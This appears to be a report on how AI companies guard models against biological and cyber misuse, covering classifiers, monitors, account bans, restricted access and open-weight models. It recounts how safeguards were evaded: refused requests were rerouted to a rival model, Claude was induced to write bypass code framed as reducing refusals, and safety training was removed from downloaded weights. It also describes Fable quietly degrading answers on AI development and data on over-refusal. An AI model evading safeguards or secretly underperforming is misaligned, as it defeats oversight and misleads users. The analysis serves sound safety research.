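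In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The block led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude.

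It was less useful for preventing misuse. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then added a test to make sure that sensitive requests never reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the job as reducing excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the written results.

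The classifiers had more effect on a researcher who spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. They blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimated that these models gave mostly clerical help, far less than its best models could have given. This was a success for the classifiers, although the estimate is Anthropic's own and the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with Claude.

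The classifiers did little to hinder the other three projects. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system, and the classifiers let it through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers used Claude to design or redesign venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes. One asked Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins these were. Anthropic said that its classifiers let the toxin work through "by design", because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

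Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

These cases are weak evidence about whether the classifiers do what Anthropic built them to do. All five involved trained scientists, and Anthropic described no amateur who tried to make a weapon and was stopped by a block. Perhaps very few tried, or the ones who did gave up after a refusal, or Anthropic missed them. The cases do show a gap in the original design. In 2025 Anthropic could say that its models were well below the level where they would help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. By September 2026 it could no longer be sure, and it had put stricter safeguards on its newest models. It also concluded that no classifier can separate good from bad intent in advanced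 biology, and that companies need to know who the user is.

Anthropic has published how often its classifiers block live traffic, but not how much dangerous traffic gets past them. This miss rate is hard to measure because dangerous exchanges are so rare that reviewers would have to read a huge number of randomly chosen exchanges to find any. A more practical method would be to regularly test the live system with known attacks and publish the share the classifiers miss. Anthropic also doesn't appear to have published whether it met its target for how rarely a highly effective universal jailbreak should be publicly available.

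Without such figures, judgments about the risk of an attack rest mainly on expert opinion. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, cite a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70 percent of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. This is a reason to want safeguards, but it doesn't show that the current ones work.

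### Attackers can use open-weight models

Perhaps the most serious objection to classifiers is that someone they block can download another model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, switch off its classifiers and cheaply remove its training to refuse. The developer can't later fix weaknesses in copies other people hold. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

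That lag is in general ability. If it also held for biology, anyone could have downloaded a model roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4 by January 2026, eight months after Anthropic judged Opus 4 risky enough for ASL-3. From then on, the classifiers on Opus 4 would have done very little to protect the public from someone willing to switch models.

The institute replies that even a temporary delay has value. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it. Governments can use this time to prepare, for example by strengthening their rules and making society more resilient to attack. This is a good argument for classifiers on each new frontier model as long as someone uses the time, though eight months is short for most governments.

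The chikungunya case partly supports the objection, because the platform's developer easily rerouted blocked requests to another company's model. But the developer and the researchers kept going to great lengths to regain access to Claude for everything else, which they probably would not have done if the alternatives had been just as good. Blocking the strongest models can therefore still make an attacker's work slower or worse, even when weaker ones are freely available.

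Classifiers also do little to stop Claude's abilities from spreading to other models. Anthropic reported that seven laboratories based in China had covertly collected Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. According to Anthropic's own research, distillation can pass on dangerous biological abilities without the safeguards, even when the collected answers contain little biology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling its models, but if the finding is right, a filter for questions about weapons can't prevent these abilities from spreading this way.

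A developer of open models can defend itself with a version of the objection, arguing that its model adds nothing to what people already have. The company Reflection made this argument in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Before releasing Beam, it ran a small trial to see whether the model helped a novice plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection acknowledged that the trial covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and that its results were not statistically significant.

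The comparison is useful for judging a single release, but it becomes misleading when every developer uses it. If each new open model gave novices 10 percent more help than the one before, the eighth would give almost twice as much as the first, yet no developer would have found a large increase. The fixed baselines in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this problem. But these companies can't make other developers use one, and each open release reduces the benefit of their own classifiers while the refusals continue to drive customers away.

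## Biological safeguards at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta

Someone Claude refuses to help can try ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, so Anthropic's classifiers protect the public better if its competitors have similar safeguards. Between April and August 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI all introduced or disclosed biological safeguards that went beyond training a model to refuse.

| Month in 2025 | Company and model | How the company judged the danger | Added protection |
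|---|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | Below its "High" threshold | A monitor that can block answers |
| May | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold | Live classifiers and the rest of ASL-3 |
| July | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High" as a precaution | A two-stage monitor on all traffic, and account bans |
| August | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached an early-warning level | Further mitigations as a precaution |
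| August | xAI, Grok 4 (released in July) | Mainly by benchmark scores | Filters on users' requests |

### OpenAI starts below its own threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which reason through a problem in text before answering. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model reached the "High" level for biology, so its Preparedness Framework did not require special safeguards. OpenAI still added a monitor, a reasoning model that looked for biological and chemical dangers and could block an answer. The company had already used a similar monitor for image generation.

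OpenAI tested the monitor on 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had collected in about 1,000 hours. In a simulation, the monitor blocked all but four, a recall (the share of dangerous cases that a filter catches) of 98.7 percent. But the red-teamers had no chance to try something else after a block, which a real attacker would do. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it relied on human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt.

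This monitor is some of the better evidence against the race-to-the-bottom thesis. OpenAI deployed it about five weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3, when neither the law nor OpenAI's own policy required it. But OpenAI expected to need one soon, because it thought its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In June, its executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level (Fortune, 2025).

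### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High"

The first such model, ChatGPT agent, came a month later. It can browse websites, run code and do multi-step research. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on July 17, said OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the company's definition of "High". OpenAI decided to apply the safeguards for that level anyway.

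OpenAI argued that each new model had improved only a little on the last, and no single improvement looked like a reason to act, but several together could carry a model over the threshold. Considering the improvements together is a sensible way to avoid the weakness in Reflection's comparison of Beam with an existing model.

Tests of ChatGPT agent gave mixed results. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. On ten very hard biology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It also partly succeeded at a task that involved evading a safeguard on obtaining pathogens. Seven experts who tried a version that did not refuse requests thought it could save skilled users days of research, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced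 person back by months.

A company could have used these results as an excuse to avoid the classification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity program called the classification a "significant step" in *Risky Business*. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification in August.

### The two-stage monitor

OpenAI assumed, as Anthropic had, that an attacker would need to question a model persistently over weeks or months. It also planned for the danger that experts would use the model to create or modify known biological threats, which was not the focus of Anthropic's first classifiers.

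OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories. "Weaponization" covers help with no likely legitimate use, such as getting around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. "High-risk dual use" covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine. General explanations count as low risk. The company trained the model to refuse the first category and to give no detailed, practical help with the second.

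The monitor then checks every conversation in two stages:

1. A fast topic filter decides whether the content is about biology at all. If it isn't, the conversation continues.
2. A slower reasoning model reads the biological content, decides which category it belongs to, and blocks the answer if it is too dangerous to show.

This saves money in the same way as Anthropic's cascade. The monitor covers users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer. Checking tool calls matters because an agent could do something dangerous while working and then write a harmless summary.

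OpenAI published results for each layer, measured on different sets of test cases:

| Layer | What OpenAI tested it on | Share handled safely or caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% | Not applicable |
| The model's own training | Risky prompts resembling real use | 96.9% | Not applicable |
| Topic filter | Content resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
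| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including past misses | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Precision is the share of a filter's flags that are correct. Low precision in the topic filter does little harm, since the reasoning monitor can clear a conversation that turns out to be about something else. The reasoning monitor's mistakes are worse for users, and about 35 percent of what it flagged in the test was acceptable. OpenAI said it deliberately accepted more false positives to catch more dangerous exchanges.

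The reasoning monitor's 83.8 percent isn't comparable to the 98.7 percent for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI built the later test, which produced the lower figure, partly from jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version of the monitor and from cases on the border between high and low risk.

If the layers fail independently and the test results hold for the same set of attacks, about 12 of 100 hard red-team prompts would get an unsafe answer from the model. The monitor's two stages would together catch about 80 percent of those (0.960 × 0.838), leaving two or three that reach the user. The real number could easily be higher, since a disguise that gets past the model may also get past a monitor built on similar technology. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the training and the monitor "moderately robust" and warned that sophisticated users might do considerably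 better than the test prompts.

### Tests by people trying to get through

OpenAI gave 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs an early version of the product with safeguards in place. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The red-teamers also reported 25 cases in which the model was too cautious.

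FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent's safeguards and found three partial weaknesses, each of which defeated some layers but not all. It thought the agent was harder to jailbreak for biology than other models it had tested similarly. But it warned that the defenses depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system. During development, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI said it had patched.

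OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped people without a biology background. Participants had an hour to answer questions on making either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. On abrin, the average score was 50.5 percent with the agent and 44.7 percent without it. On anthrax, it was 36.9 percent with the agent and 37.8 percent without it. These results make a large benefit unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible because the trial was designed to detect only a large effect. An hour-long test also provides little evidence about how much the agent would help someone who kept trying for months.

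### Account bans

If the monitor misses a harmful answer, OpenAI relies on finding the user before they can do much with it. Software scans conversations for signs of biological misuse, and human reviewers, including biological threat specialists, decide whether to ban the account. OpenAI also looks for banned users who return under another name, and says it may notify the police in extreme cases.

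In a rehearsal, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through this process. All the red-teamers active on those days were queued for human review, and the staff banned them. This is encouraging, but red-teamers who request dangerous biological information all day are easier to spot than someone who asks one careful question a week from several accounts. OpenAI described the bans in the system card but didn't report how many real users it had banned for this reason, so outsiders can't tell how often the process leads to a ban.

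OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alternatives to banning a flagged account. OpenAI can now watch the account more closely, apply stricter refusals to it, or cut off only its access to advanced biology. These milder responses suit a system in which most flagged people are innocent. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also attach an identifier to each of their own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without blocking the whole business.

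### The GPT-6 generation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and kept it at "High" for biology. By then, safety training had made the model's abilities harder to measure. Astra scored 63 percent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent. But many of the wrong answers were refusals, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. The higher figure is the cautious one to use, because a jailbreak may get past the refusals.

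The next level up, "Critical", applies to a model that can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or that can create one without human help. Astra stayed below OpenAI's warning levels on all four tests for this level. OpenAI called those warning levels preliminary and said they were hard to set, and for three of the tests it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The conclusion that Astra is not "Critical" is therefore much less certain than four passes suggest.

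OpenAI has kept the two-stage monitor and, with GPT-5.6, added activation classifiers, which work much like Anthropic's linear probe. It uses them for higher-risk cases. If they detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it.

Astra refuses more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the increase affects legitimate requests too:

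| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biological requests handled safely by the model alone (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely by the model alone (OpenAI) | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology requests refused by the model alone (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Requests that should be refused, refused with safeguards on (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests refused with safeguards on (SecureBio) | 1.0% | 4.7% |

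In SecureBio's test, false refusals became almost five times as common. OpenAI accepted this even though frustrated biologists can easily switch to Claude or Gemini, which is the opposite of what the race-to-the-bottom thesis predicts. Astra still answered about one in six requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Some of those answers may be fairly harmless, since SecureBio had noted that the earlier model's answers varied a lot in risk.

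OpenAI is also spending more on looking for weaknesses. It estimated that one part of its automated red-teaming for Astra used computing equivalent to 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, not counting the computing used to run the attacking models. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $300,000.

### A weakness that outsiders found before release

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 2026, and was also rated "High" for biology and chemistry. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a problem that OpenAI's outer defenses would have hidden from ordinary users.

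SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous DNA sequences past the screening that suppliers use. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused 2.1 percent of these requests. Previous models had refused all of them in the same test. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, using a method that a user could have applied to the original sequence.

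SecureBio reported this on October 30. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request all along, so the public was probably never exposed to the problem. The fix still mattered because an attacker may get past the classifiers and because OpenAI relaxes some restrictions for vetted scientists.

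The episode is good evidence that outside testing and several layers of safeguards are useful. It also shows that a company can unintentionally lose a safeguard from one model to the next, since the previous model had passed the same test two months earlier. SecureBio had the model for under three weeks, which was enough for this problem but would leave little time for one that takes longer to fix.

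### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind sets a warning level below each of its capability thresholds, so that it has time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on difficult problems, had reached the warning level for CBRN weapons. The model had enough technical knowledge to matter at some stages of some scenarios. Google had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold, but added mitigations as a precaution.

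Google's warning level has the advantage of giving the company a planned moment to act before a model reaches the threshold, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to do about models that might already have crossed one. But a warning commits Google to less than a crossed threshold does. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it concluded that this model had not reached the CBRN threshold either. A company could stay in this position for several generations of models, close to the threshold but never officially past it.

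### xAI's late disclosure

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly for this. About six weeks later xAI published a model card, which described filters that screen users' requests for biological and chemical weapons, along with a new risk management framework. For those six weeks, anyone outside the company who wanted to know how well Grok 4 was protected had to find out by attacking it.

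A filter that checks only requests costs less to run than one that also checks answers, because it runs once and never has to interrupt the model, but it is easier to fool. Someone who hides a question in code words, or splits it into harmless-looking parts, may get a plainly dangerous answer that an output filter would have detected. Anthropic and OpenAI both check answers as well as requests for this reason. Still, xAI went from having no published safeguards to having a specific filter between two of its competitors' announcements, while it was trying to catch up with them.

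### Meta and the makers of open models

For most of this period Meta published the weights of its main Llama models, so it could not enforce a monitor like OpenAI's. Meta offers Llama Guard, a classifier whose categories include weapons of mass destruction. It helps businesses that want to prevent harmful chatbot output, but it does not stop someone who wants a weapon, because anyone who downloads a Llama model can run it without Llama Guard.

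This makes Meta's decision whether to release a model at all more important. Under its 2025 framework, that decision depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark under a revised framework without publishing its weights. Keeping the weights private lets Meta run safeguards on its own servers and improve them after release, though Meta also had commercial reasons to stop giving away its best model.

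Other developers of open models have added fewer safeguards. By December 2025 Mistral and Zhipu, which both publish model weights, had not even published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. They may have some internal safeguards, but any monitoring they do covers only people who use their own services.

OpenAI faced the same limit when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because it could not monitor the models after release, it first trained the larger one further to try to make it as dangerous in biology as possible, and concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" threshold. That test is much more informative than checking whether the released model refuses, since an attacker can remove the refusals. But it works only while open models stay below the threshold; once one crosses it, the developer has to withhold the weights or accept the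 risk.

### Imitation or a common response

OpenAI's first biological monitor was in service before Anthropic's classifiers and grew out of OpenAI's own work on image generation, which does not fit a simple story in which Anthropic led and the others copied. Early in 2025, both companies had seen signs that their models were getting close to helping novices. They had written their thresholds long before, drew on some of the same biosecurity specialists, and planned for a similar attacker. They would therefore probably have acted within a few months of each other even if neither had been watching the other.

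Imitation probably explains more of the companies' behavior. Two months after Anthropic adopted ASL-3 without proof that it was necessary, OpenAI used nearly the same reasoning for ChatGPT agent. This put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage because Anthropic, its closest competitor, was already refusing similar questions. OpenAI's activation classifiers also appeared after Anthropic had published its design for a probe. Neither case proves that OpenAI copied Anthropic, since engineers who want a monitor that needs little extra computation have good reason to use numbers the model has already computed.

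xAI is more likely to have acted because of public criticism than because of a test result. It released Grok 4 before publishing anything about its biological safeguards, and disclosed them after competitors' employees had complained and three other companies had announced theirs. If rising capability alone had driven the change, xAI would likely have disclosed the safeguards when it released the model.

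Developers of open models provide the best test of the two explanations, because their models also became more capable. If greater capability were enough to produce safeguards, these developers would have adopted them too, some months later. Most have not, and the safeguards that closed companies copied from one another would not work on downloaded weights anyway. The spread of biological safeguards in 2025 therefore depended on companies that kept control of their models and cared about their reputation among competitors and critics.

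## Limiting who can use the strongest models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can choose who uses it. People without access can't jailbreak the model, so restricting access can stop attacks that a classifier would miss, but the company gives up sales. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022, when it had little revenue to lose, and another model in April 2026, when it had far more.

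### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

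Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. On June 2 Anthropic added 150 organizations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

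A head start helps defenders only if they can use it, and finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the models found. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by CyberScoop, warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

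Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The free use is a smaller sacrifice than $100 million suggests, because that figure presumably counts usage at list price ($25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens), and free use can win customers. The larger cost was nine weeks of sales to everyone else, which is hard to estimate. Anthropic may not have had the computing power to serve many more people, in which case it lost fewer sales by restricting access. When it released a cheaper successor in June, it warned that demand might exceed capacity and planned to remove that successor from subscription plans after two weeks.

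### One model in two forms

Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview on June 9 under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), both are the same underlying model at the same price, less than half that of Mythos Preview. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards in three areas. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

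Fable 5's misuse classifiers looked for three kinds of request:

- In cybersecurity, they covered finding and exploiting flaws as well as the other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it.
- In biology and chemistry, they covered most requests of any kind, not just questions related to weapons.
- They also looked for distillation by developers of competing models.

When a classifier detected one of these, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable, and the user got a notice. This was safer than letting Fable answer because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

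That protection weakens as the fallback model improves. By August, Anthropic was sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, on which Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 percent. For a task like this, switching to Opus removes very little ability, so the protection comes almost entirely from Opus's own classifiers.

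Before release, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours testing the cybersecurity safeguards in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Within days of release, researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards. Their report led the US government to impose export controls and Anthropic to suspend both models on June 12.

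Fable 5 also had a restriction that users could not see. Fortune (2026) reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described how Fable would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure for training large models. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Users may trust a deliberately poor answer, whereas a fallback notice lets them know to try another product. The restriction also made Fable less useful to people building competing models, so it is poor evidence that the company made a sacrifice for safety.

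### The block on biology

Biologists lost the most from the launch. Silicon Canals described tests by journalists in which the question "What are mitochondria" and others about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms were sent to Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling found that the classifier interrupted new coding sessions on essentially the first turn.

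Anthropic had done this on purpose. It was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups doing very risky research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus shells that carry gene therapies into cells. They did this better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

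According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Programmers and lawyers would therefore rarely have noticed the safeguards. But as with the earlier classifiers, the blocks fall more heavily on biologists than the average over all users shows.

The safeguards also put Anthropic at a disadvantage in public comparisons with its rivals. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic scored Fable 5 as zero on some computer and office tasks where the safeguards intervened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log instead of in the answer, so independent evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

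### The August revision

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology block. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday health and classroom questions and give doctors more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

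The announcement does not give the new classifier's miss rate. Anthropic said only that it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The 85 percent figure therefore shows how much easier the model became to use, but not whether it became less safe. Suppose Fable gets 10,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and the old classifier stops all 10,000. A new classifier that stops 1,500 cuts fallbacks by 85 percent whether it catches all ten dangerous requests or only five, and users would hardly notice the difference.

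The old block stopped nearly all requests that were recognizably about biology, so narrowing it could at best keep the miss rate for those requests the same. A small increase might well be worth it to let people ask about their blood tests, but outsiders can't judge that trade without knowing the miss rate. Publishing such a figure is feasible, since OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent's monitor in 2025. Anthropic has given a figure for one narrow case in cybersecurity. According to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, a retrained classifier was more than 99 percent effective at blocking the technique that the Amazon researchers had reported. That is weak evidence of how well it blocks techniques nobody has reported.

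Anthropic changed its cybersecurity safeguards next, when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. It said the new safeguards produced 60 percent fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules, which now let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software but still don't let it write code to exploit them. Some requests that the old classifier had correctly blocked therefore counted as false positives under the new rules. In June, the Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards to find flaws of this kind. Allowing such searches may be sensible, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. But within three months of a launch it called deliberately cautious, Anthropic had loosened its safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity, and each time it announced how many fewer people they would interrupt.

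### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread across several conversations. For example, someone might request each step of a hacking operation from a different account so that no single request looks dangerous. To detect such attacks, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for all use of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including use through other companies' cloud services. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it.

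Some businesses previously had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data, and a bank or hospital may have strong reasons to want one. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned customers that safety monitoring and possible government access to their data had become closely related questions. This burden fell on large corporate customers, whom Anthropic had the most reason to keep satisfied.

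Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement after less than three months. With Fable 5.1, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data on cloud infrastructure the customer controls and runs automated safety checks there. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. This could preserve much of the benefit, although a customer misusing the model would be reviewing itself. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic presented the change as a response to customer feedback. It relaxed the old protection before the replacement was ready, as the race-to-the-bottom thesis would predict, but its investment in a replacement is harder to explain under that thesis.

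### Trusted access

Broad blocks are easier to justify if people with a legitimate reason can be exempted. The security company Escape, when it joined both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs, pointed out that a request to find a flaw in a login system and prove it can be exploited is the same whether it comes from an attacker or the system's owner. Trusted access programs therefore check who the user is instead of what they ask.

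| Program | Who can get in | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals with paid accounts | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
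| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Professional biology research with Mythos |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work |
| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use biology |

Anthropic introduced the three cybersecurity levels on October 6, when it expanded a simpler program that had covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the checks. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document, may have to take a live selfie, and can expect an answer in about two days. A company that wants Red Team Access must also state that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices, and provide evidence of its work,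 such as an industry accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. It still forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every level.

Companies vouch for many of their own security controls. If a company overstates them, an attacker might gain access to the model by taking over an approved employee's account. Anthropic limits the damage by keeping data on most approved users and by capping the number of users at the two higher levels. It also does not yet let approved companies build products in which their own customers can prompt the model.

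Access for biologists took longer. Anthropic said in June that some would get it "in the coming weeks". It still had no program open in August, but by September 1 it had enrolled its first participants in one developed with the US government. The program was then invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs, and only American organizations could use Mythos 5.1. By the time of Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply. To join OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an institution asks its account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety, security and planned use. Approved users still can't get help with weaponization.

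OpenAI has given more people access to its models for cybersecurity work. Tech Jacks Solutions contrasted OpenAI's thousands of verified defenders with the roughly 40 organizations that had Mythos Preview in the spring, and noted that checking thousands of people well is harder than checking 40. Broader access is also fairer to small firms. Neither approach establishes intent, since credentials can show that someone is a competent biologist but not what they plan to do. All five misuse cases that Anthropic described in September involved working scientists. Checks on identity and location might still have stopped these users, because all five had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions.

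### Lost sales or an earlier launch

Releasing Fable 5 with its safeguards brought Anthropic less revenue than releasing it without them, but brought that revenue sooner than waiting for better safeguards would have. Anthropic wrote openly that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and later that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Its representative Penn told Fortune (2026) much the same on launch day.

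The choice was attractive because, by a rough estimate, the broad block would lose Anthropic far less revenue than waiting. If the block lasted eight weeks and Anthropic earned nothing from the 5 percent of sessions with a fallback, it would lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of Fable sales. Waiting eight weeks would have lost 56 days of Fable sales, although customers would have kept paying for Opus. Unless the fallbacks annoyed users enough to leave, the loss from the block was probably less than 2.8 days, because those users still got an answer from Opus.

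The biology block is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic sacrificed much for safety. It also isn't evidence that Anthropic cut safety, because blocking almost all of biology protects the public at least as well as the finer classifier that Anthropic would have spent those weeks building. The hurry mostly hurt biologists, who had to use a weaker model. In cybersecurity, the hurry may have hurt safety too, since the UK AI Security Institute had only a brief initial window to test the model and outsiders found a bypass within days of launch.

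Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April is better evidence of a sacrifice. No law required it, and Anthropic thought its competitors would need months to match the model. But that lead also meant Anthropic gave up less by holding the model back, because customers could not buy a comparable one elsewhere. Project Glasswing therefore fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. A stronger test would be a company withholding a model when a rival is already selling one just as good.

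OpenAI's response is harder to reconcile with a race to the bottom. On April 30, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, although it could have undercut Anthropic by advertising open access to people Anthropic had turned away. OpenAI had recently criticized Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI gave up less than Anthropic did, because it restricted a specialized model and let in many more people, but it still tightened access.

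### Complaints about marketing and favoritism

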